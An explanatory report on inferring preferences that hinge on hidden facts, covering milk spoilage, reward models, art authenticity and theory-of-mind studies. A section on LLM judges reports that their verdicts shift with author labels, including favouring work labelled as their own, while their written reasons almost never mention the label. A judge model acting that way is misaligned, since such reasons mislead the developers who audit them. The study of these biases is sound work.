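# Inferring preferences that depend on facts an item does not show

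## The problem: an item's worth can depend on facts the item does not show

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to work out what people want so that a machine can act on it. A program learns from people's choices, ratings and comparisons to score items it has not met before. The score is usually based on what the program can observe of the item itself, such as the words of an answer or the pixels of a picture. But people often also care about facts the item does not show. Someone pouring milk cares whether it has gone off, and a collector cares who painted a picture, though neither fact may be visible. This report is about how a machine should infer preferences that depend on such facts.

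Suppose a household robot is making breakfast, and there is a carton of milk in the fridge. The robot has not read the date, and the carton looks the same whether the milk is fresh or spoiled. Serving fresh milk is worth +10 to the household, serving spoiled milk is worth −100, and throwing the carton away is worth −3 in either case. One carton in five is spoiled. The expected utility of an action is its average worth, with each possible case weighted by its probability, so the expected utility of serving the milk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = 8 − 20 = −12.

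| | Fresh (80%) | Spoiled (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the milk | +10 | −100 | −12 |
| Throw it away | −3 | −3 | −3 |

So the robot should throw the carton away, even though the milk is probably fine, because one bad serving cancels the gain from ten good ones. The numbers are invented. With these payoffs, serving is better only if the chance of spoilage is below 13/110, or about 12%.

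Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives a well-known earlier example of this problem. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl yields either a six-egg omelet or no omelet and five ruined eggs. Throwing it away may waste a good egg. The cook can also break it into a saucer first, but then has a saucer to wash. Savage defines an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state of the world. The milk table works the same way: each row is an act and each column is a state. The robot could also check first, by turning the carton around and reading the date. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much effort looking takes compared with the mistakes it prevents.

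### One score for two different cartons

The worth of an item is u(a, z), where a is the item as the learner sees it and z is the hidden fact. An item can be an object, a text, an action or an outcome. In the kitchen example, the items are the actions of serving this carton and throwing it away. Their values are u(serve, fresh) = 10, u(serve, spoiled) = −100, and u(throw away, z) = −3 for any z.

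The household's wishes, as a function of a and z together, did not change between Monday's carton of milk and Tuesday's. But an observer who sees a but not z will record that the household welcomed a carton one day and refused an identical one the next. This is a preference reversal, in which the items stay the same but a change in the circumstances switches which of them is better.

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use this distinction in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* and suggest that many, perhaps most, of the questions developers ask human raters call for non-basic judgments. Which of two answers to a medical question is better may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the better answer to a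 technical question may depend on how much schooling the reader has had.

If the learner fits a score u(a) that leaves out z, it has to give every carton the same number, and no number is right for all of them. Even using the correct average, −12, means throwing out every carton, four good ones for each bad one. More data of the same kind will not help, because the extra records also lack the date. Worse, the most common way of learning preferences can miss even the correct average.

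### Learning from comparisons

Researchers mostly collect preference comparisons, which record which of two items a person preferred, instead of asking people to score each item. The usual reason, which Lambert gives in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, is that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Comparing items is also much easier than scoring them consistently.

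A reward model is a model that learns from many such comparisons to give each item a single score. Developers then use the score to train or select behaviour, for instance by generating many answers and keeping those that score highest. To get from comparisons to scores they need an assumption about how the two are related, and nearly always it is the Bradley–Terry formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two items, then

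P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

When two items have equal scores, each wins half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring item wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the scores have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook of deep learning theory, therefore warns that a reward model is a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

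In the milk example, a person who has read the date on every carton serves the fresh ones and throws away the spoiled ones, so serving wins 80% of the comparisons. To match that, the formula must score serving higher than throwing away by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.4. A robot that acts on these scores will serve the milk every morning and lose 12 points on average, when throwing it away would lose 3.

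Every one of those choices was sensible, and the robot recorded them all correctly. But a comparison records only which option was better, not by how much. Serving won by 13 points (+10 against −3) four times and lost by 97 once, and the record shows only four wins and one loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that when a deciding fact is missing, no method can always recover expected utilities from comparisons alone.

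The fit would not reveal the problem either. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that the usual practice assumes underlying scores exist, and they work out when scores can represent a set of comparisons. For example, no three scores can reproduce a pattern in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. But with only two options, any split short of unanimity fits the formula exactly. An 80–20 record could come from one careful person who knew every date, or from careless people choosing between two options of known and slightly different worth. The fitted scores are identical, and in both cases the minority of choices looks like noise.

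The main alternative to a reward model is an AI judge, a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare items. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, describes such judges as cheap to set up and widely used, in evaluation as well as training. *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains that a judge receives its criteria in the prompt each time it is used, whereas the training data fix a reward model's criteria. This matters for hidden facts because a developer can tell a judge that freshness matters and include the date in the prompt, but can't do the same with a reward model that never had dates in its training data. The judge still has to be given the fact or be able to look it up, and then it has to use it.

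### Who knows the date

The robot can serve spoiled milk for four quite different reasons, depending on who has the date and what they do with it.

The person may know the date when the robot does not. For example, a householder reads the date on the back of a milk carton and says to throw it out, but the robot stores the instruction with a picture of the front. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that influenced the person's judgment but is never given to the model that learns from it. In their similar example, raters' preferences depend on the day of the week or the month of the year, and the model ignores when each comparison was made. The term is broader than "hidden fact" because it also covers things that are not about the item, such as which rater made the comparison. The natural fix is to store the date with the choice, if the date was recorded.

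The robot may also know a relevant fact that the person does not. Suppose someone half asleep reaches for a carton of milk that the robot has already scanned and found to be five days past its date. If the robot assumes the person knew the date, it will conclude that they like old milk. In fact, they want fresh milk and falsely believe the carton is fresh, so the robot needs to separate the preference from the belief. Storing the hidden fact (here, the date) with the choice fixes the data in the previous case, but it makes this case worse unless the robot also tracks whether the person had seen the date.

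It may also be that nobody has read the date yet, though it is there to read. In that case the robot may understand the household's preferences perfectly. Everyone agrees about spoiled milk, so more data on preferences would not settle what to do with this carton. The robot still has to decide whether to look at the date, as with Savage's saucer. If looking were impossible, the expected utilities in the table would determine what to do.

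Finally, both may have the date and the robot may still fail to use it. The date is in the prompt, in plain text, but the model scores the carton much as it would have without it. Supplying the date therefore can't fix the problem. The model weighs its input badly, and correcting that takes different training or a different design. Pitis and colleagues wrote their paper largely to find out how much language models respond to context they are given.

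In all four cases, somebody gets a glass of bad milk at breakfast and can't tell from the milk which of the four happened. This is a problem because the repairs differ and one of them can backfire.

### Dates, origins and exceptions

Hidden facts also differ in kind. Three kinds matter most here, and any of them can turn up in any of the four situations.

The milk is an example of an item whose worth depends on a date. Smell is a poor guide to whether milk is safe, which matters most. The UK's Food Standards Agency advises against the sniff test for any food with a use-by date, because nobody can smell the bugs that cause food poisoning. The US Department of Agriculture's *Food Product Dating* explains that the bacteria that make people ill are a different type from those that produce bad tastes and odours. Milk may instead carry a best-before date, depending on the manufacturer. That date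 is about quality, and the UK agency does allow sniffing there. The printed date is only evidence about the true z, which is the state of the milk, since milk left out of the fridge can spoil well before that date. A regulation's date comes closer to being the deciding fact itself, because a regulation that lawmakers replaced last month is no longer in force, even if its text still seems sensible.

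An item's provenance is who made it, how, and whose hands it has passed through. According to the Gemological Institute of America, even a trained gemologist cannot tell a natural diamond from a man-made one by sight, and a conclusive answer takes specialised laboratory equipment. Provenance is harder to learn about than spoilage. People usually notice bad milk once they drink it, so a robot could in principle learn from the consequences, but someone can wear a man-made diamond for a lifetime without anyone noticing. People also differ over how much origin matters. Hardly anyone wants spoiled milk, but one buyer may insist on a mined diamond while another prefers a man-made one, so the learner has to know something about the buyer as well as the diamond.

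An exception is an uncommon circumstance in which a usual rule or preference does not apply. *Context Matters* (2025) gives the example of a household robot that could always ignore the stove until one day the stove became too hot to be near. The household has always put safety ahead of speed, and the heat changes only how much the stove matters. Traditional methods would still have the robot learn a new set of preferences from scratch.

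Exceptions are especially difficult because the data may contain none. If one carton in five is spoiled, any reasonably large batch of records will include some spoiled cartons, but a circumstance that arises once in a thousand times has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of being absent from 500 records. A model that ignores this circumstance can still make the right choice 999 times in 1,000. That accuracy would look excellent, but it would not measure how bad the remaining case is.

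## Originals, copies and AI-made pictures: when worth depends on who made something

In 1937 *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold for a huge sum as a Vermeer. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) recounts how its value collapsed overnight when people learned that a forger, Han van Meegeren, had painted it. In the notation of the milk example, a (the picture itself) was unchanged, and people had only found out that they were wrong about z (who painted it).

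Spoiled milk makes people ill, but the forgery affected its owner only by turning out not to be a Vermeer. So perhaps people don't really want originals and just follow the price. This question can't be avoided when a machine learns from their choices, because its score for an item will either depend on who made it or not.

### Experiments with originals and duplicates

*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why people value originals more than identical duplicates. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence. The other half read that one artist had painted it and another had seen the result and copied it. The first group gave the two paintings similar values. The second group valued the copy especially low and the earlier painting especially high.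 Both groups judged the same two pictures, so a difference in beauty or skill can't explain the result.

In another experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. Some read that the maker worked by hand and others that machinery did most of the work. According to Jarrett, handwork raised the value of the sculpture a good deal but made far less difference to the furniture. Newman and Bloom concluded that originals have special value because people see them as the result of a unique creative act and because people care that the artist physically touched them, a factor they call contagion.

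Asking people for a value has a weakness, because someone who doesn't care about originals could still give the copy a low figure, knowing that other people do care. In two later experiments, published as *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?* (2014), Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith avoided this problem by asking instead whether a duplicate was still the same thing as the original.

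The first experiment used an invented object called Tamble. As Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* explains, a college student makes a wax model, takes a rubber mould from it and pours in liquid plastic. The original is then lost, and either the student or someone else casts another from the same mould. Half the participants read that Tamble was a sculpture and half that it was a tool. People mostly accepted the new tool as Tamble, whoever had cast it. They were less willing to accept the new sculpture, but more willing if the student had cast it than if someone else had. With only 37 participants, all undergraduates, the experiment provides little evidence about the size of the effect. But the design is very clean, because the object and the way it was made were the same in both groups, and changing one word made the object's history matter.

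In the second experiment, researchers asked 303 adults about a painting called *Dawn*. Mould is destroying the painting, so the gallery hires a different artist to make an identical copy, and then the original is lost. According to Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People*, the researchers varied whether the artist had painted *Dawn* by hand or instructed an assistant, whether the design was the artist's own, and whether the artist was proud of the work or considered it a sell-out piece for a hotel lobby. Only the first had a strong effect. People were more likely to say that the copy was not *Dawn* if the artist had painted the original by hand. One participant explained, "It is a copy, it has no soul."

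Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015), in *The Mind in the Object*, accept that people pay extra for originals and handmade things but disagree about why. They think people value the maker's control over how a personal expression took shape in the particular object, and that the maker's touch is incidental. If an artist makes three clay models and assistants or machines carve each one in marble, all three marbles are originals on their account, because each comes from a separate act of expression. If the artist makes one clay model and a machine carves three marbles from it, the marbles lose value, even though the artist touched the marble in neither case. In six experiments, they found the effect for objects with a symbolic meaning but not for objects that people judged by function or looks. That fits the furniture and the plastic tool. Similarly, making a watch by hand does not make it more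 accurate, and a cheap quartz watch keeps better time than the most expensive mechanical one.

"By Rodin" could mean that Rodin carved the piece himself, that he modelled it and others carved it, or that it is one of twelve casts from his model. The competing theories attribute the premium to different facts, and a learner whose data recorded only the artist's name would have none of them.

### Can history be part of what a thing is worth?

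None of these experiments shows that the participants were right, and there is a philosophical argument that they were wrong. G. E. Moore held in 1922 that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature, so two exactly similar things must have the same intrinsic value. A perfect copy of a Vermeer would then be just as good in itself as the original. The original could be worth more only as a means to something else, such as making money by selling it.

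Christine Korsgaard, in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), pointed out that this argument treats two questions as one. The first is whether a thing's value comes from the thing itself or from its relation to something else, and the second is whether people value it for its own sake or as a means. People can value something for its own sake even when its value comes from outside it. Shelly Kagan's example, in *Rethinking Intrinsic Value* (1998), is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen is valuable because of what Lincoln did with it, although it writes no better than other pens of its day, and a museum that keeps it does not keep it to write with. If Kagan is right, a preference u(a, z) in which z is an event in 1863 is not confused.

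Nelson Goodman defended originals in a different way in *Languages of Art* (1968). Suppose someone has a Rembrandt and a copy side by side and can't tell them apart. Goodman argued that knowing which is which still matters to how the person should look at them now, because it is a reason to search for differences and may train the eye to find them. His best evidence is van Meegeren's fake Vermeers, which fooled experts in the 1930s. Once people could compare a group of known fakes with known Vermeers, even amateurs could see the difference. This is a good argument about actual forgeries, but it is weaker for a copy that nobody will ever be able to distinguish, the case Newman and Bloom asked about. In that case, the defender of originals has to rely on something like Kagan's pen.

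*Engaging with the Past* (Matthes, 2013) argues that something valued for its history, even a father's ring, need not be irreplaceable, though people often assume it must be. On this view, such things are worth valuing for the connection with the past that they provide, and sometimes another object can provide it too. If Lincoln had changed pens halfway through signing a document, either pen might provide the connection. So a household robot that has broken an heirloom ring can't assume that no substitute is acceptable, and it certainly can't assume that an identical ring from a jeweller is. It would have to know which connection the owner cared about.

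### Scarcity, status or error

Sceptics argue that a perfect copy is worth as much as the original, and that people value the original more for a less respectable reason. There are three main possible reasons.

Scarcity is the easiest explanation to test, and it accounts for only part of why originals are worth more than copies. Originals are usually one of a kind, and rare things cost more. In the bronze experiment, the benefit of handwork was larger when the sculptor had made only one cast. But in the covered-bridge experiment, people valued the copy less even though everyone had read that only one of each painting existed. Kreuzbauer and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment in which a program generates new motifs in the style of Mondrian. Each motif is as rare as a real one, yet few people would expect it to be worth as much.

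Status and resale value are harder to rule out. In October 2013 the graffiti artist Banksy had a street vendor sell originals in Central Park without saying whose they were. The first sale took four hours, and the customer bargained two canvases down to $30 each. Chicago Booth puts their value at $150,000 or more apiece. Clearly the passers-by were not responding to anything in the pictures, but one would expect this result whether people care about a picture's history or about owning something impressive. A better test would use objects that impress nobody, such as worn toys with no resale value. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom reported in 2008 that young children often refused an exact copy of a favourite toy and wanted their own one back. That is attachment to one's own past and not to an artist's, so it shows only that a preference for originals can exist without a market.

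Adler (2023), a legal scholar who studied the art market, makes the strongest version of the social argument, calling the authenticity on which that market depends "protean, often arbitrary, and ultimately a mutually agreed upon fiction". This may well be true, but it doesn't mean a machine should ignore authenticity. Money is also a mutually agreed fiction, and accepting a perfect counterfeit banknote is still a bad idea. If a collector wants a work that the market accepts as authentic, the hidden fact is whether the market accepts it. That can change, so a learner that worked out from old sales what counts as an original may be wrong about new ones.

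The remaining possibility is that the preference rests on an error. If people pay more because they think a piece of the artist's soul is in the paint, they are paying for something that isn't there, and a helpful agent might reasonably discount the preference. One participant's remark about the soul in the *Dawn* experiment is hard to defend, but another wrote that the copy "wasn't touched by Frederick's hands", which is true. *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophical paper on these experiments, similarly accepts that contagion may have its roots in magical thinking but denies that this makes it plainly irrational. To separate what a particular buyer wants from what they believe, an agent can correct the false belief and see if the preference survives.

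So the sceptic is right about some objects and some buyers. For tools and furniture, a good copy seems to be about as good as the original, and people say so. For art, scarcity doesn't explain why people prefer originals, but the other two explanations are probably part of the truth. Someone acting for a buyer doesn't need to settle the philosophical question if they know whether that buyer would mind a copy.

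### Fifty pictures without labels

In all these experiments the researchers told people where the object came from, but people online mostly have to guess. In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 made by humans and 26 by image generators, and asked readers which ones a human had made. The organiser had left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands. The median reader got 60% right, where guessing would give 50%.

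Readers also named their favourite picture, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, used the answers of all 11,123 participants to examine how liking a picture relates to beliefs about who made it. The 9,152 participants who named a favourite and judged who made it believed it was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people believed this about the same pictures 54.6% of the time.

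That comparison could mislead if, say, people who trust everything also have distinctive taste. So Chen and colleagues fitted an equation to every judgment by every person i of every picture j:

judged human(i, j) = β × favourite(i, j) + α(i) + γ(j) + error

Here α(i) adjusts for how readily a person calls pictures human-made in general, and γ(j) adjusts for how human-made a picture looks to everybody. After these adjustments, β is the extra chance that people call a picture human-made when it is their own favourite. It was 22.1 percentage points overall, almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human-made ones (22.4), and positive for all 50 pictures. The effect was not just people recognising famous paintings they already loved, since it was 22.6 points among those who had seen none of the pictures before.

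None of this helped them identify human work. AI-made pictures were 55.6% of the favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures that the same people judged, so liking a picture was, if anything, a slight sign that AI had made it. Among people who said they loathed AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and four in five of that group thought a human had made it. A recommender that learned only from their favourites would send them more AI art.

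These people may have liked the pictures because they thought a human had made them. They may just as well have thought a human made them because they liked them, reasoning that a picture that moved them must have a person behind it. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right. To see why, suppose 100 people look at one picture of unknown origin, with these invented results.

| | Believe a human made it | Believe AI made it |
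|---|---|---|
| Like it | 30 | 10 |
| Don't like it | 25 | 35 |

If belief drives liking, 55 people decide that the picture is human-made and 55% of them like it, while 45 decide that it is AI-made and 22% of them like it. If liking drives belief, 40 people like the picture and 75% of them conclude that a human made it, while 60 don't like it and 42% of them conclude the same. Both accounts give the same four numbers in the table, so collecting a million more viewers would make those numbers more precise without showing which account is right. In general, P(liking, belief) equals both P(belief) × P(liking given belief) and P(liking) × P(belief given liking), so data on liking and belief together fit either direction.

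But if all 100 viewers are told that AI made the picture, only 22 will like it on the first account, while 40 still will on the second. Somebody deciding whether a gallery app should show the origin of its pictures needs to know which account is right, and can find out only by changing one of the two things and observing the other.

Chen and colleagues list two more possibilities. Viewers may sense intention in a picture, which makes them both like it more and think a human made it, or they may simply want to give consistent answers. To narrow down the explanations, they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing the author of each. The chance of a "human" guess again rose with liking, by 11.5 percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale, even though these readers rated the AI poems well above the human ones on average (5.30 against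 4.18).

The poetry experiment also gave some groups an author for the poems, which is the closest thing in the data to a proper intervention. Attributing the poems to named poets raised ratings by 0.81 points compared with attributing them to an AI program. In the group that had to guess, readers who thought a poem was written by a human rated it 0.89 points higher than readers who didn't. So belief about origin does affect liking, and the effect is large enough that it could account for the whole gap in the guessing group, though it may not. Some of the 0.81 points may reflect respect for a known poet rather than a preference for human authorship, and liking could also be influencing belief.

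### The same text under another author's name

Experimenters can easily show an AI judge the same text twice and change only the label saying who wrote it, which is difficult to do with people. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Under each pair they added a sentence about each author, for instance that a human expert wrote the first response and that the second came from an unknown source. Then they swapped the labels and asked the judge again.

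When judging factual answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the first response 62% of the time when it was labelled "expert" and the other "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The label alone therefore changed at least 18 verdicts in 100, and possibly more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. Replacing "expert" with "human" reduced the difference to 7 points. Overall, the judges favoured experts over humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown sources.

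*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and also counted how often their explanations mentioned the label. These are the results for stories, with one labelled as written by a human and the other by a language model.

| Judge | Shift towards the "human" story (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 1.5% |
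| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 25 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama3-70B | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 7 | 0% |

The judges nearly always explained their choices by the quality of the writing, though they could mention labels. When the label was about the author's education, Qwen mentioned it in 76% of its reasons for factual verdicts. For stories it mentioned the label in only 13%, even though its verdicts on stories shifted by 74 points. A developer who checks a judge by reading its explanations will therefore miss most of the labels' effect, and needs to swap the labels and compare the verdicts.

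In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with a different label, which said whether the judge itself had produced the work. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so the judges had no prose style by which to recognise their own work. Without labels, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges. Those two barely distinguished between selections, giving at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

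The preference came back when the selections were labelled. Calling a selection "your own" instead of another language model's raised its score by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, with an increase for all ten judges. The selection's true author had no detectable effect. Most judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, but Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. When the items were research proposals instead of story ingredients, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered them for feasibility. Because the label's effect varies, subtracting a constant from every score would not remove it.

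*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested whether an answer's label affects how models rate it and whether they correct its mistakes. Across 40 model versions, an answer scored only 0.105 points higher out of seven when the prompt attributed it to the model itself. In the matched cases, all 34 versions that could be compared corrected every wrong answer under either label. Because none failed, this test could not show a difference between labels, and harder mistakes might still show one. But a judge can evidently be a little partial to an answer labelled as its own and still recognise that it is wrong.

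### When the author should count

Marioriyad and colleagues assume that a good judge ignores the labels entirely. This is mostly fair for their experiment, because they asked which response was better and the labels were made up. But it is wrong as a general rule. For example, a judge that gave *The Disciples at Emmaus* the same score whether it was attributed to Vermeer or to van Meegeren would be ignoring the fact that the buyers cared about most.

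It is also too strict for some factual answers. Suppose a judge reads a medical explanation that it can't check and thinks it 60% likely to be right, which is odds of 3 to 2. If right answers are twice as likely as wrong ones to come from experts, then by ordinary reasoning from evidence, learning that an expert wrote it doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Now suppose the judge has worked through a calculation and is 99.9% sure that it contains a mistake. The same label raises the chance that the calculation is right only from 0.1% to 0.2%. It should hardly matter here, because it is only evidence of whether the answer is correct, and the judge has already checked that directly.

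The collector's case is different because someone who wants a Vermeer still cares who painted it after learning everything about the surface of the canvas. This suggests telling the cases apart by asking whether the person would mind a change in origin if everything else they could care about stayed the same. A student who has a correct proof won't reject it on learning that a beginner wrote it.

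Ordinary preference data rarely include that comparison. If expert answers usually win, the person choosing may value expertise itself, or may want correct answers and have noticed that experts tend to give them. A reward model trained on such data may learn to reward the expert label. It would then score an expert's wrong answer above a beginner's right one, even if the person only wanted correct answers.

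Neither the label's wording nor the kind of item reliably shows whether the maker matters. The label "made by a human" reads the same on a painting and on a sum. Goodman noticed that copying out a poem letter for letter produces the poem itself, whereas an exact copy of a painting is still a copy. That could suggest counting the maker for pictures and ignoring the author for text, a rule that works in many cases but not all. A teacher marking an essay wants to know that the student wrote it, and a condolence letter means less if a chatbot composed it, however well it reads. A diagram showing which valve to close is as good from an image generator as from an illustrator, as long as it shows the right valve.

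## The hidden food truck: telling what a person wants from what the person knows

Someone buying a picture usually has to judge who made it, and may be wrong. A high bid can come from someone who cares a great deal about originals, or from someone who cares less but is confident that this picture is one. An observer who sees only the bid has to infer both what the buyer wants and what the buyer believes.

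People make such inferences all the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. The obvious explanation is that he wanted a book and wrongly thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be looking for the night drop box.

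### Lunch from a truck that is not there

The researchers studied these inferences with short animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but the campus has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from the office door, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then goes back and eats at the Korean one.

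Observers judge that he likes Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation. Going through the six possible orders of preference gives the same answer.

| Order of preference, best first | Would he walk past the Korean truck? | Would he turn back from the Lebanese truck? |
|---|---|---|
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | No | Yes |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | No | Yes |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Yes | No |
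| Lebanese, Mexican, Korean | Yes | No |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | Yes | No |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Yes | Yes |

Only the last order fits both parts of the walk. The student must also have thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, or he would not have gone to look.

It is harder to tell how likely he thought he was to find Mexican food. Suppose the detour reduces his enjoyment by 10 points. If he likes Mexican food 20 points more than Korean, looking is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance of finding it is at least 50%. If he likes it 100 points more, a 10% chance is enough. So his path reveals the order of his preferences, but it fits a strong desire for Mexican food and a low expectation of finding it just as well as a weaker desire and a higher expectation.

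The researchers' computer model does the same reasoning with probabilities instead of strict elimination. It considers many imaginary students, each with different tastes and different initial beliefs about the far spot. Each one sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and usually takes the action with the highest expected utility, counting a small cost for every step. The model then raises the probability of those students who would have been likely to walk the observed path. For a single action, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write this as

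P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The percept is what the student sees, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right covers planning, the second covers learning, and the third covers seeing. The last factor is what the observer believed before the student moved.

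### How closely people and the model agreed

In the first experiment, 16 people watched the animations and rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues correlated the average ratings in 73 scenarios with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

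| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second model makes the same mistake as the robot that saw someone half asleep reach for old milk and concluded that they liked old milk. It did much worse on beliefs, as expected, but it also did worse on desires. So an observer who only wants to know what someone likes still has to consider what that person knows.

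The full model's results are good, but less impressive than they look in the table. The movement-only model, which had ten weights fitted to the ratings, predicted beliefs about equally well. For desires, nearly all the full model's success came from telling apart seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, its predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings. The 2011 paper reported similar correlations, 0.90 and 0.76, but both papers appear to describe the same 16 people, so this is not a replication.

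A second experiment asked 176 people to infer where three food carts were from the path a person took. Participants knew that the person liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that either the Afghani or Burmese cart might be closed. In one scenario, the person sees the north spot, walks on to look at the west spot, and returns north to eat. The north cart can't be an open Afghani one, because the person would have stopped there. If the west cart were Colombian, the person would have gone on to look for Afghani food in the east. So the west cart must be Afghani and closed, the north cart Burmese, and the east cart Colombian. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and across all scenarios their judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the model's.

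An observer who already knows what someone wants can learn a hidden fact by watching that person act on it. For example, a robot that sees a householder read the date on a milk carton and pour the milk down the sink can conclude that the milk was probably spoiled, without reading the date itself.

All of these correlations measure agreement with human observers. They can't show whether the inferred preferences were correct, because the animated student had no real preferences. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan quite well when walking towards food, but that observers could wrongly expect them to plan as well in other situations.

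### People who are ignorant and give in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, dropped the assumption that people plan well. In one of their scenarios, someone going to a vegetarian cafe takes a long route towards a noodle shop, which is closed, instead of a shorter route past a doughnut shop. The person may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, wanted to avoid the temptation of doughnuts, or just been wandering.

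Their model weighs these explanations together. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route makes most sense if they like noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of whether they like noodles. The researchers also asked people to explain this route and a similar one. Out of four kinds of explanation, the three that people found most likely matched the model's top three, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

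In another test, someone ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. On the cafe visit, they took the long route, apparently to avoid temptation. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe, although they had chosen doughnuts more often. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed. That is too close to an even split to show that most people reason this way, but it suggests that many were not simply counting choices.

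The usual alternative is to treat mistakes as random noise, which doesn't work for false beliefs. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, but someone who wrongly believes the noodle shop closes on Mondays will stay away every Monday. A year of records would make it look as though they dislike noodles on Mondays.

False beliefs can also fade with experience, so later choices may be better evidence than earlier ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer what someone wants when that person starts out choosing badly and improves. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

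### Two buyers who both pay 100

The student's walk at least showed which truck he liked best. A single price can reveal less. Suppose a buyer would pay 50 for a picture known to be a copy, and pays 100 for one that may or may not be genuine. If p is the chance, in the buyer's opinion, that it is genuine, and m is the premium the buyer puts on a genuine one, then

price = 50 + p × m

The price is 100, so p × m = 50. Many pairs of numbers fit, and here are two of them.

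| | Buyer A | Buyer B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the picture is genuine | 10% | 50% |
| Premium for a genuine picture | 500 | 100 |
| Pays when the origin is uncertain | 100 | 100 |
| Pays once a certificate shows it is genuine | 550 | 150 |
| Pays once a certificate shows it is a copy | 50 | 50 |

We could not tell the buyers apart by watching them pay 100 apiece for a hundred more such pictures, or by showing them that the picture is a copy, since both would then pay 50. But an agent buying for them needs to know the difference. If a certified picture costs 400, the agent should buy it for A, who would gain 150, but not for B, who would lose 250. Experiments suggest that many people value originals more than copies, but they don't show how much more this buyer values them.

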